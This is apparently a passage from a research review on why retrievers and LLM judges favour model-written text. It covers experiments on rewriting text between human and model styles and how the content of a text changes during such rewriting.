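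The retrievers were trained in different ways. Some learned from search queries paired with passages that annotators had marked as relevant, with other passages as wrong answers. Unsupervised retrievers learned without such labels, and general-purpose ones learned from mixtures of data. In the table, each pairing of a retriever and a dataset is one result.

| Retrievers | Results favouring Llama 2's versions | Range of scores |
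|---|---|---|
| 5 trained on relevance labels | 70 of 70 | −0.340 to −0.010 |
| 5 general-purpose | 29 of 70 | −0.236 to 0.642 |
| 3 unsupervised | 16 of 42 | −0.348 to 0.428 |
| The same 3 after training on relevance labels | 38 of 42 | −0.282 to 0.121 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they compare the same retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a large collection of queries and labelled passages. The training moved 34 of the 42 results towards Llama 2's text. In the other eight, the retriever had already favoured Llama 2's versions and came to favour them less. One retriever, Contriever, went from −0.273 to −0.004 on a question-answering dataset. So the training seems to move retrievers towards a mild preference for model text, whether they favoured it more or less than that before.

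Llama 2's versions were often shorter than the originals, which might have helped them rank higher. Huang and colleagues had another model lengthen them without changing the meaning, and the retrievers trained on relevance labels still ranked them above the originals.

The researchers' explanation is that retrievers learn from their training data to associate fluency with right answers, and so favour Llama 2's rewrites. Passages that annotators mark as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest of the collection, and the rewrites tend to be more fluent than the originals. To test this, the researchers varied the wrong answers used in training. When the wrong answers were passages marked as relevant to other queries, and so presumably just as fluent as the right answers, the average score was only −0.023. When they were passages from the collection chosen for their similarity to the right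 answer, it was −0.109. That fits the explanation, but the similar passages also made the training task harder, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't vary fluency alone.

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) also followed retrievers through training, using Llama 2's versions of two datasets. SciFact contains scientific claims to check against abstracts, and NQ320K contains questions with passages that answer them. The table gives the percentage of queries for which Contriever's top result was the human version of a correct passage, and the percentage for which it was Llama 2's version.

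| Contriever's training | SciFact: human | SciFact: Llama 2 | NQ320K: human | NQ320K: Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 27.7 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| MS MARCO | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| Same dataset, human passages | 26.0 | 30.7 | 41.7 | 14.6 |
| Same dataset, Llama 2's versions | 20.0 | 36.0 | 22.1 | 36.7 |

On NQ320K, training on the human passages made Contriever rank the human version first nearly three times as often as Llama 2's. Training on Llama 2's versions of those passages reversed the preference, even though both tests compared the same texts. Clearer writing by Llama 2 would not easily explain why its passages ranked so much lower after training on human text. This is good evidence that, at least on this dataset, the retriever's preference depends on which version it was trained on.

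This is only a partial explanation, since MS MARCO also consists of human text, yet training on it shifts retrievers towards Llama 2's text. Xion and Nejdl don't resolve this. Their other retrievers also gave less consistent results. One still favoured human passages on NQ320K after training on Llama 2's versions. Another favoured Llama 2's text on SciFact by a wide margin after training on MS MARCO, but it had become so inaccurate that the margin comes from about 20 correct top results for Llama 2's text and 9 for human text, out of 300 queries.

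### Whether predictability explains it

An earlier hypothesis held that retrievers mistake low perplexity for relevance. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

Perplexity = exp[−(1/n)(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)]

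If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/10, the text's perplexity is 10. Model-written text usually has lower perplexity than human text. Huang and colleagues measured MS MARCO passages with Qwen3-8B and found a mean perplexity of 15.0 for the human versions and 11.1 for Llama 2's. Llama 2's mean was lower in all 12 text collections used to build their datasets.

Xion and Nejdl tested the hypothesis on matched pairs. For each query, they took the correct human passage and Llama 2's version of it, and checked whether the one with lower perplexity also received the higher relevance score. By chance, this would happen in 50% of pairs. With Contriever on SciFact, it happened in 42.2% of pairs before MS MARCO training and 46.1% afterwards. So even after training led Contriever to favour Llama 2's text, it gave the higher score to the less predictable passage slightly more often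 than not.

The weak point is how they measured perplexity, or how predictable each passage was to the retriever itself. They attached the word-predicting layer of BERT, an older language model, to the retriever's encoder. That layer hadn't been trained with the altered encoder, so its probabilities may be poor, and a meaningless measure would also give a rate near 50%.

Huang and colleagues used an ordinary language model instead, and correlated perplexity with relevance scores over about 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages. The correlations ran from −0.033 to −0.021, which is the predicted direction, but even the strongest accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. However, most of these pairs involve passages on different subjects, and those differences would hide a modest effect of predictability. Neither test is decisive, but I think together they make it unlikely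 that perplexity alone explains much of the bias.

These studies show that rewriting a human passage with Llama 2 changes its rank, and that the retriever's training determines whether the rank rises or falls. Because the rewriting goes in only one direction, they don't show that style caused the change. A paraphrase may also state the answer earlier or drop an irrelevant sentence, which would be a good reason to rank it higher. Llama 2's versions all carry both kinds of change, so the ranks can't separate their effects.

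### Résumés and the screener's own version

In the hiring study mentioned earlier, Xu and colleagues used language models as judges and made the model versions in two ways. They started with 2,245 résumés from a résumé-building site, written before language models were in wide use. Each had a short summary at the top. In the main experiment, the researchers deleted the summary and had a model write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest of the résumé. They then showed the same model both summaries, without the rest of the résumé, and asked it to choose the stronger candidate.

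The model's input did not include the human summary, so this experiment compares HH with something much closer to MM. In a follow-up, the model polished the human summary instead, with instructions to keep every claim and add nothing, which gives a true HM cell.

Before any adjustment, eight of the nine models in the main experiment chose their own summaries more often than those written by people. The gap ranged from 26 to 98 percentage points, where 98 means a model chose its own summary 99% of the time and the person's 1%. Because the models' summaries might simply be better, Xu and colleagues controlled for quality with a regression and with human raters.

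The regression predicts each choice from measured differences between the two summaries:

log-odds of choosing the model's summary = β₁ + weighted differences in text features

The features include length, long words, emotional tone, confidence, pronouns and grammatical words, plus two measures of how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé. β₁ is the preference that remains when two summaries score the same on all these features. The table shows β₁ as a gap in percentage points, calculated by applying the study's formula to its published coefficients.

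| Model, as writer and judge | Fresh summary against human | Polished summary against human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1 | −6 |

For the eight models that favoured their own fresh summaries, the gap is smaller with polishing. The difference between the columns, 33 points for GPT-4o, could be due to origin, but also to style, because a polished summary keeps roughly the length and structure of the human one and so may be less fully in the model's style. We can't tell from the two columns how much each contributes.

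The fresh summaries differ in content from the applicants' own. In one published example, the applicant's summary describes a friendly attitude and skill with network problems, while GPT-4o's mentions fluency in English and Twi, a degree from Ohio State, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. The judge saw only the summaries, so Xu and colleagues' statement that the two versions hold the candidate's attributes constant is true of the complete résumés but not of what the judge compared. A screener asked for the stronger candidate has good reason to prefer the one with more qualifications listed. The summaries also differ in length. The human ones ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, and a quarter had 32 words or fewer.

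The regression doesn't solve this problem. Most of its features, such as tone, confidence and pronouns, describe style at least as much as quality, so holding them constant removes part of any preference for style. It accounts for a degree or a second language only through the two measures of similarity to the résumé. β₁ therefore measures neither the effect of style nor a preference with quality held constant.

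The human raters provide a better check. Nine of the 18 people Xu and colleagues recruited compared human summaries with those by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B. Each judged 30 pairs without knowing who wrote them. All three models consistently chose their own summaries, even where raters thought the human summary was better, which suggests the models weren't only rewarding better writing. However, the raters had to pick the summary that represented the original résumé more effectively, and could open that résumé, whereas the models had to pick the stronger candidate. A summary that crams in every job might make the candidate look stronger even if raters thought it represented the résumé less effectively.

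Xu and colleagues suspect that models favour text they recognise as their own. When they told the judges not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI wrote the résumés, GPT-4o's gap fell from 82 to 61 points and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 30. But in the same instruction, they also told the judges to focus only on the quality of the content, which alone might have changed their choices. Self-recognition also can't explain why GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, by 39 points before adjustment.

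The polishing experiment shows that an applicant gains by having the screening model polish the summary, if that model is one of the larger ones tested, all from 2024 or earlier. But the prompt asked for text that sounds "clearer and more polished", so the rewriting effect is partly a result of that request. A screener that had no preference for model style but judged clarity well would also have preferred many of the polished versions.

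### One research idea, fifteen versions

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the rewriting effect more directly in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. They took ideas from 600 papers at two machine-learning conferences and used DeepSeek-V3 to produce 15 versions of each, including an unchanged copy. One version was a plain paraphrase. Others were wordier, more confident, more visionary, or more insistent on the idea's novelty or practical value. Some also changed the substance by removing the support for the idea, adding a logical flaw or adding useful detail. Language models then scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

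The paraphrase has been through DeepSeek-V3 just as the confident version has, so it serves as a control for the rewriting effect. Ji and colleagues build this into their Style Bias Index. For a version p, the index averages the following over ideas and scoring criteria, where J is the judge's score and "plain" is a version stripped of rhetoric:

|(J(p) − J(plain)) − (J(paraphrase) − J(plain))|

The plain version cancels out, leaving the absolute difference between the styled version and the paraphrase. For four general-purpose judges, the index averaged 0.566 points. Because the index uses absolute values, differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. A judge that scored the confident version half a point higher for one idea and half a point lower for the next would have an index of 0.5 but no preference for confidence. The index therefore measures how unstable scores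 are when the wording changes, which is a problem for anyone ranking ideas, but it doesn't measure a preference for any style.

A low index isn't necessarily good either. When OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, also received background literature from the idea's field, its index was only 0.078, but it never scored the version with better substance higher. It apparently gave nearly everything the same score. The four general-purpose judges scored the better version higher in 50.4% of such pairs. Because ties count as failures in this measure, that figure doesn't necessarily mean they were guessing.

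Clarity was the criterion most sensitive to style, with an average shift of 1.185 points. This shift may not be bias, because clarity is a property of the presentation. A wordy version of an idea may be less clear than a plain one, in which case a judge should give it a lower clarity score.

To check that the rewrites changed only the presentation, two annotators compared 320 pairs of originals and rewrites. They found the same scientific substance in 93.1% of pairs and the same scientific quality in 90.9%, and judged the difference to be mainly one of style in 97.9%. The published breakdown covers only 240 of the pairs, 40 for each of six kinds of rewrite. In it, the annotators found the same quality in 95.0% of pairs for the plain paraphrase, 90.0% for the confident version, and 82.5% for a version that combined visionary language with claims of novelty and usefulness. So the strongest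 style changes also changed perceived quality most often, and comparing them with the paraphrase can't remove this effect, because the paraphrase doesn't share it.

These percentages also count pairs without showing whether the altered texts got better or worse. "Same quality" is also a coarse label, which two annotators could reasonably give to a pair in which one version is slightly easier to follow. A model scoring each version separately might give that version half a point more for clarity.

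## Rewriting model text into human style

To fill the MH cell, a rewriter has to make the model's listing for the clamp lamp read as though a person had typed it, without changing the information in it. This is harder than rewriting the seller's listing because the rewriter is usually a model too. Its ordinary style is what the researcher wants when it rewrites a person's text, but here it has to avoid that style. Told to sound human, it might write: "Need more light at your desk? This clamp lamp has you covered! Bendy arm, sturdy clamp, fits desks up to 5 cm. Just add a bulb." This is more casual than the original but still reads like an advertisement, and few people selling a lamp would write it.

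Much of this ordinary style seems to come from post-training, in which developers take a model that only continues text and teach it to follow instructions and give answers that raters like. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which haven't had post-training, with their post-trained versions. Both continued the same openings from human-written abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. Pangram, a detector of AI text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Base models can therefore write text that detectors classify as human, but they are a problem for this design because they haven't learned to follow an instruction such as "rewrite this listing".

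If a rewrite only partly changes the style, the effect of style will look too small and the effect of origin too large, so researchers need a way to measure how much of the style changed.

### Checking that the style has moved

One check uses a style embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text. Its training gives texts by the same author similar lists, even if the texts are about different things. Researchers usually compare two lists, a and b, by their cosine distance, which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction:

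Cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six embeddings on Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. With the best one, LUAR, the average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people. Given one pair of each kind, LUAR places the same-author pair closer together about 96% of the time, compared with 88% for the weakest embedding.

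A rewrite can get a good embedding score by copying phrases from the target author, even if the style of the rest of the text doesn't change. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, add that longer texts give an embedding more to match. The four-cell design also defines human style as the features typical of people writing in a genre, which is broader than closeness to one seller's writing. It would therefore make more sense to compare the rewritten listing with many human listings.

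Classifiers of model text, such as Pangram, detect model habits directly. But a low score only means that the text lacks the patterns the classifier has learned. Base models in Anand and colleagues' experiment got low scores even though the only human contribution was the opening. A high score may also partly reflect the text's topic, as was possible in *ARB*. If a classifier still flags the rewritten lamp listing, the likely reason is leftover model style, but the listing's topic could also contribute.

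The third check is to show someone the unlabelled text and ask who wrote it. This comes closest to what a judge might notice, but the answer depends on what exactly the person is asked. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), an audit of tools that make AI text sound human, offers two answers. "Human" means that a person wrote the text and no language model generated or rewrote it, while "AI" means that a model generated it or that an AI tool rewrote an AI draft. A human listing that a model has rewritten in model style fits neither. A better question for checking style would be whether the text reads like a person's. Even then, a reader might recognise the seller's listing by its mention of the two years on the workbench, a detail that changing the style can't add to the model's listing.

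It helps to run the checks on human writing first. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) did this in *Catch Me If You Can?*, using emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts by 400 people.

| Check | Result on genuine human texts (%) |
|---|---|
| Classifier says correctly whether two texts share an author | 88–91 |
| Classifier puts the true author among its top five guesses | 80–96 |
| Text is closer to its author's measured style than to anyone else's | 69–82 |
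| GPTZero labels the text human | 99–100 |

By the third measure, between 18% and 31% of texts match another author better than their own. Rewrites that fail this measure at the same rate do as well as the author's own writing.

### Instructions and examples

The simplest method is to tell a model to write like a person. Few studies seem to have measured how well this works on its own, since most also give the model something to imitate. One reason to expect poor results is that human style is hard to describe, whereas model style is narrow enough to write down. *Humanized but Still True?* includes a prompt for turning human passages into model prose, with rules that require consistent sentence length and generic adjectives, forbid contractions, slang and fragments, and say "Turn verbs into noun phrases where you can". Reversing these rules would give contractions, fragments and uneven sentences,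 which only some people use, so a model that applied all of them to every text would produce a new uniform style.

A model can be given examples of a person's writing instead of a description of their style. Wang and colleagues gave six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, five texts by one author and a summary of a sixth, and asked them to write the sixth in the author's style. The models came reasonably close for news and email, which have more fixed conventions, but did worse on blogs and forums. GPTZero could still readily identify their output as AI-written, and adding more examples helped only a little. These results are discouraging for product listings by amateurs, which resemble forum posts more than news.

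Gupta and Ishihara tested how well six newer models, available in January 2026, could imitate 100 reviewers. They picked reviewers whose style varied little between reviews, which should have made the task easier, and consistency was in fact the best predictor of success. An imitation passed if its distance from the reviewer's own writing was below 0.265, the value that best separates same-author pairs from different-author pairs. Most models did poorly on this test, and their texts were largely separate from the human reviews in the embedding space. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but it reused sentences and phrases from the examples far more than human authors repeat themselves.

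For the MH cell, this kind of copying is worse than an ordinary failure. Suppose a model gets the seller's old listings as examples and copies "mine has been on the workbench for two years" into the new one. The new listing does better on the style check, but it now contains a claim that wasn't in the model-written original.

### Changing the model's activations

Researchers can also intervene while the model is writing. A model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. In activation steering, the researcher records the activations h for a text in the target style (y⁺) and for a paraphrase in a contrasting style (y⁻), and takes the difference. Adding a multiple of that difference, set by α, while the model writes pushes its output towards the target:

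s = h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)

h′ = h + αs

Tran and colleagues argue that an author's style has several parts and that a single difference mixes them together. They compute a separate difference for each of tone, perspective, structure and figurative language, then combine them so that conflicting parts don't simply cancel out. The table shows their results on Reddit posts. The prompting and steering methods use the small model Llama 3.2 3B, while TinyStyler is a separate model trained for the task.

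| Method | LUAR style score | Overlap with the author's sample | Length relative to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a sample of the author's writing | 0.849 | 0.591 | 23.5 |
| Prompt with a description of the style (STYLL) | 0.636 | 0.092 | 11.9 |
| Steering with one difference | 0.626 | 0.065 | 2.6 |
| Steering with four combined | 0.656 | 0.039 | 0.9 |
| TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.068 | 4.4 |

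The simple prompt gets the best style score by a wide margin, but only because the model largely reproduced the author's sample. The other four methods are within 0.03 of one another, so by this measure steering is only slightly better than describing the style in words. Steering's main advantage is that its rewrites stay close to the source's length. In a direct comparison using Qwen3-4B, people preferred the steered text to TinyStyler's in 114 of 185 judgements, excluding ties.

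In Tran and colleagues' tests on Reddit posts, the style score rose until α reached about 0.5. Above that, similarity in meaning to the source dropped sharply. A researcher using this method may have to choose between removing more of the model's style from the lamp listing and keeping the description accurate.

Anand and colleagues removed model style instead of adding a person's. They calculated the average difference in activations between each post-trained model and its base version, using only 25 examples, and subtracted that component as the post-trained model generated text. For 8 of the 11 models, the share of texts that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B, it fell by less than 6. The researchers had used Pangram to choose the layer for the intervention, so its results are biased in the method's favor, but two detectors not used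 in that choice also flagged fewer texts from every model. This method is closer to what the four-cell design needs because it doesn't tie the result to one author. But the models were continuing human-written openings, so the method may not remove model style as thoroughly when the input is a listing written by a model.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen texts. To teach a model to rewrite, researchers need pairs of texts with the same content, one in model style and one in human style. Such pairs rarely occur naturally, so *Small Is Enough* created them from human writing. It used three small models to paraphrase paragraphs from one scientist's papers, then trained another model to turn each paraphrase back into the original. This training changed only an adapter for this author, a small set of weights added to the model. The study compared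 adapters for four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The adapters did little to recover the scientist's own style on 73 paragraphs kept out of training. A classifier trained to separate his paragraphs from the paraphrases gave the rewrites an average probability of 0.51 to 0.53 of being his, close to its decision threshold. A second measure, based on sentence length, punctuation and similar features, also barely changed, but it depended mostly on paragraph length, and the rewrites kept the length of their inputs.

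The five model judges saw more change. They rated how AI-written each text seemed, from 0 (completely human) to 10 (completely AI).

| Text | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Scientist's original | 3.47 |
| Rewrite by an adapter, all sizes | 5.34 |
| Rewrite by the 7-billion-parameter adapter | 4.45 |
| Paraphrase that the adapter started from | 6.85 |
| Text a small model wrote from scratch | 8.44 |

If we treat the scale as a distance, the rewrites went 45% of the way from the paraphrases back to the originals, and the largest adapter's rewrites went 71%. These figures are rough because the texts came from only eight source paragraphs, no people took part, and the judges disagreed, with Mistral giving the originals 7.67 and the text written from scratch 6.00. The rewrites also started from human-origin texts in model style, namely paraphrases of the scientist's own paragraphs. Text written from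 scratch seemed more AI-like to most of the judges, and they didn't rate any rewrites of it. The MH cell starts from this kind of text, which could well be harder to convert.

*Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) also used pairs of AI and human passages, but aimed at human writing in general. BART-large (406 million parameters) beat the much larger Mistral-7B on every measure that compared the output with the human reference. *Small Is Enough* found almost no difference in automatic scores between adapter sizes, although its judges tended to rate the larger models' rewrites as more human. A shortage of suitable pairs may limit rewriting more than the size of the model does.

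The most convincing human style came from training on much more text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Pangram flagged 3% of the excerpts these models wrote, compared with 97% of excerpts from models that were only prompted with 20 samples of the author's work. But the fine-tuned models wrote new text from a description of the content. Filling the MH cell this way would mean reducing the lamp listing to a description and regenerating it, which could lose the model's original choices just as extraction loses the seller's.

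### Expert and lay readers

Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested which texts people preferred. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, and the models, to imitate well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Each imitation was based on a description of the content of a real excerpt by the author. The same writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated lay readers then compared unlabelled human and model excerpts. They chose either the better-written excerpt or the one closer to the author's style.

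The study reports its results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the model's text divided by the odds of choosing the person's, so experts' odds ratio of 8.16 in favour of the fine-tuned models' style means they chose the model's excerpt 74% of the time. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the model, with the figures for prompted models converted from the published odds ratios.

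| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Closer to the author's style | 29 | 74 |
| Experts | Better written | 27 | 58 |
| Lay readers | Closer to the author's style | 51 | 80 |
| Lay readers | Better written | 57 | 70 |

The prompted excerpts are roughly model-origin text in model style, and the fine-tuned ones are model-origin text in human style. On this reading, experts objected to the model style but not to the model origin. Lay readers mildly preferred the prompted models' writing and liked the fine-tuned writing more.

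This reading needs some caution because the two columns contain different texts, not the same texts in two styles. The prompted excerpts came from three models imitating 50 authors, and the fine-tuned ones from GPT-4o imitating 30. Fine-tuning on someone's complete works may also teach a model which details to pick and how to pace a scene, which readers would reasonably count as quality. There were also only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, one per author, each paired with three human ones. But the fine-tuned model won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, so a few lucky excerpts don't explain the result.

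Experts were less likely to choose a prompted model's excerpt when it had a higher Pangram score. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that link, and all three measured style features together accounted for 25.4%. Most of the link therefore came from something else, so counting a few familiar model habits is not a reliable way to check a rewrite. After fine-tuning, the share explained by clichés fell to 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

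### Restyling answers for model judges

There is less evidence about how removing model style affects model judges' decisions. The closest experiments are on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output over comparable output from other sources.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated a model's self-preference score as the difference between two win rates for its answers, one with the model itself as judge and one with a panel of reference judges standing in for true quality. They then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in each pair into the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous".

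| Judge | New style for both answers | Score before (points) | Score after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

These scores depend heavily on the panel. In the main experiment, which had three reference judges instead of two, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.6 and the 70B model 0.4. Dropping one reference judge moved each score by 2.9 points, more than the whole change for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

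Adding the two scores in a pair cancels out the panel's judgments, because its win rates for the two models always sum to 100%. The total is the sum of the win rates that the two models give themselves, minus 100, so it is the same with either panel. Restyling reduced this total from 22.0 points to 8.6 for the Llama pair and from 10.4 to 7.1 for the Qwen pair. The choice of panel therefore doesn't explain the reduction, which is larger for the Llama models.

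It is less clear that style caused all of it. If rewriting made the answers more alike in quality or content, each judge's choices would also drift towards 50% and the total would shrink in the same way. To show that the content survived, Chen and colleagues plotted embeddings of one model's answers before and after rewriting, and the two sets overlapped. But such a plot would barely change if rewriting altered a number or dropped a caveat. Neither target style is human, so the experiment shows the effect of removing two models' own styles but not of making their text sound like a person's.

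Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, made much smaller changes. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices, then judged pairs of answers that included their own. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Another model replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. After the swap, Mistral Small chose the right answer in 33.5% of these cases, up from 26.8%, and Kimi K2 in 32.2%, up from 28.8%.

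Two checks suggest that the swaps didn't make the explanations worse. Human raters found no difference in quality across 2,500 comparisons, and judges reacted much less to the same swaps in other models' answers. Judges also became worse at picking out their own answers, though sometimes only slightly. Kimi K2's success rate, for example, fell from 67.0% to 65.9%.

Mahbub and Feng expected more thorough rewriting to work better, so they had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer to put both answers in the judge's style. But the judges then recognised their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often. The researchers suggest that once the styles match, a judge compares what the answers claim and favours the one it would give itself, even when it is wrong.

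In another experiment, the researchers paired the competitor's correct choice with an explanation by the judge, and the judge's wrong choice with an explanation by the competitor. The three stronger models became more likely to pick the correct choice even though it contradicted their own answer, so agreement isn't the only influence. They may have favored the familiar wording or found the explanation more persuasive.

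A drop in answer quality could also explain the paraphrasing result. The judge rewrote only the competitor's answer, so if paraphrasing made answers vaguer or less accurate, only the competitor was at a disadvantage. The quality checks covered the two-word swaps, and a full paraphrase can do more damage. It would have been fairer to have the judge paraphrase both answers.

### When a preference survives restyling

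If a judge still prefers the model's lamp listing after a rewriter has put it into human style, something in the text must be causing that preference, because the judge isn't told who wrote the listing.

Rewritten texts may keep some model style. Given the results above, this is the first explanation to suspect when a detector, or a reader who isn't told which texts are which, can still pick them out. The bendy-arm version of the listing, for example, would probably still be recognizable as model-written.

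The other possible explanation is content. The model's listing mentions that the arm directs light where the buyer needs it, and calls the clamp sturdy. A judge trained on similar data may favour a listing that includes these details, much as Mahbub and Feng's judges may have favoured claims they agreed with. A good rewrite deliberately keeps these details, so their influence on the judge counts towards the origin effect. A measured origin effect can therefore be a preference for shared content.

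Mahbub and Feng left out pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. Pairs that give the same answer would be useful here, because a judge can't prefer one of them for its conclusion. If the judge still favoured its own response after restyling, the cause would have to be the explanation or leftover style. With product listings, a researcher could give the seller and the model the same short list of facts before they write, which would leave them less room to differ in what they mention. It would also help to restyle first drafts by several models. A judge that likes model style in general should favour all of these drafts over the seller's, while one that responds to shared beliefs should favour drafts by its own model most.

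## How content and quality change during rewriting

When a judge prefers the model-style version of the seller's lamp listing, it may be responding to something the rewriter changed besides the style. This leakage takes three main forms. The rewriter may change a claim, so that "fits desks up to 5 cm thick" becomes "fits any desk". It may change the quality by correcting a typing error or untangling a sentence. Or it may keep every claim but change the emphasis, for example by moving the mention of the missing bulb to the end of the listing, where fewer buyers will notice it. Each of these changes can distort the split between the effects of style and origin.

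### Altered claims

Rewriters often remove expressions of uncertainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. One report listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause.

To measure such changes, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 mini each source and its paraphrase without telling it which was which, and asked which expressed more certainty. They ran every comparison in both orders and counted a tie if the model chose a different text each time. On 240 pairs that people also judged, the model's answers correlated with the human consensus at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average person. People agreed with one another only weakly, so a verdict on one pair means little, but averages over hundreds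 of pairs are more reliable.

The table gives the percentage of paraphrases that changed the certainty and the number of increases per decrease. The ratios also include results from a second task for each kind of text, which was to write either a news version of the finding or a plain-language version for patients.

| Model | Science: changed (%) | Science: increases per decrease | Radiology: changed (%) | Radiology: increases per decrease |
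|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 0.9 | 25.8 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 1.5 | 29.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 1.7 | 24.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 2.0 | 31.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 1.0 | 38.3 | 0.6 |

For the four-cell design, the direction of these changes matters more than their frequency. If a rewriter makes as many claims more certain as less certain, the errors mostly add noise, which a larger sample can reduce. If it mainly makes claims more certain, the rewritten texts may gain with judges that dislike hedging, as the reviewers of conference papers did in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues. Averaging over both directions of rewriting cancels that gain only if the human and model drafts hedged equally. If people hedge more than models, the human drafts gain more, and the style effect looks larger than it is.

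Instructions make changes in certainty less one-sided, but reduce their frequency less. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the level of certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell only from 50.6% to 40.1%, but increases and decreases became about equally common.

Repeated rewriting can distort a text further. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first pass. An experiment that rewrites every text twice, as *RATE* does, therefore risks more drift with some kinds of text than with others.

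Models can also change how strongly a text supports its side of an argument. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), nine models improved social media posts about six contested subjects, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. The researchers scored each original and rewrite from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), then subtracted the original's score from the rewrite's. Gemma 3 12B shifted posts towards "in favour" on every subject except atheism, and most other results were similar.

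The subjects included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the shift may come less from politics than from a general habit of sounding positive. This is hard to settle because the scoring method compares a post's embedding with the average embeddings of human posts for and against the subject, and a cheerful tone might move the embedding without changing the opinion. But the scores moved in the expected directions when Tsirtsis and colleagues gave the models an ideological viewpoint to adopt, so they measure opinion at least in part. In a product listing, a habit of sounding positive would be an awkward form of leakage, since enthusiasm is part of the tone but also conveys to the buyer that the lamp is good.

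### Added points and lost facts

A rewriter may also add claims. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had models polish peer reviews that people wrote in 2017 or earlier. Some polished reviews contained new technical criticism. In one example, the reviewer had praised an idea, asked about the training procedure and suggested an application. The polished version contained a recommendation to reject the paper, a request for more experiments and a criticism of one design choice as arbitrary. None of these appears in the published extract from the original.

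Saha and colleagues traced the additions to three features of the request. It included the paper under review, which gave the model material for new criticism. It did not explicitly tell the model to preserve the technical content. It also set a word limit above the length of the draft, which models treated as a target. As the researchers changed these features one at a time, the share of reviews with new content and the share that Pangram classified as AI-written both fell.

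To check many reviews for additions, the researchers asked Gemini whether each polished review contained technical information missing from the original. For 88% of 50 pairs, its answer matched the label that two of the researchers had agreed on. That is accurate enough to compare prompts, but the check would let some faulty texts into an experiment.

Facts can also disappear or change when a rewriter puts model text into human style. Commercial "humanizers" do this rewriting so that detectors will classify the text as human-written. *Humanized but Still True?* tested 11 of these tools on model-written texts, including essays, marketing copy and news articles. A program extracted the numbers, names and quoted passages from each source and searched for them in the rewrite. Each tool changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the 20 sources that contained any. When only numbers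 and names were counted, the range was 11% to 58%.

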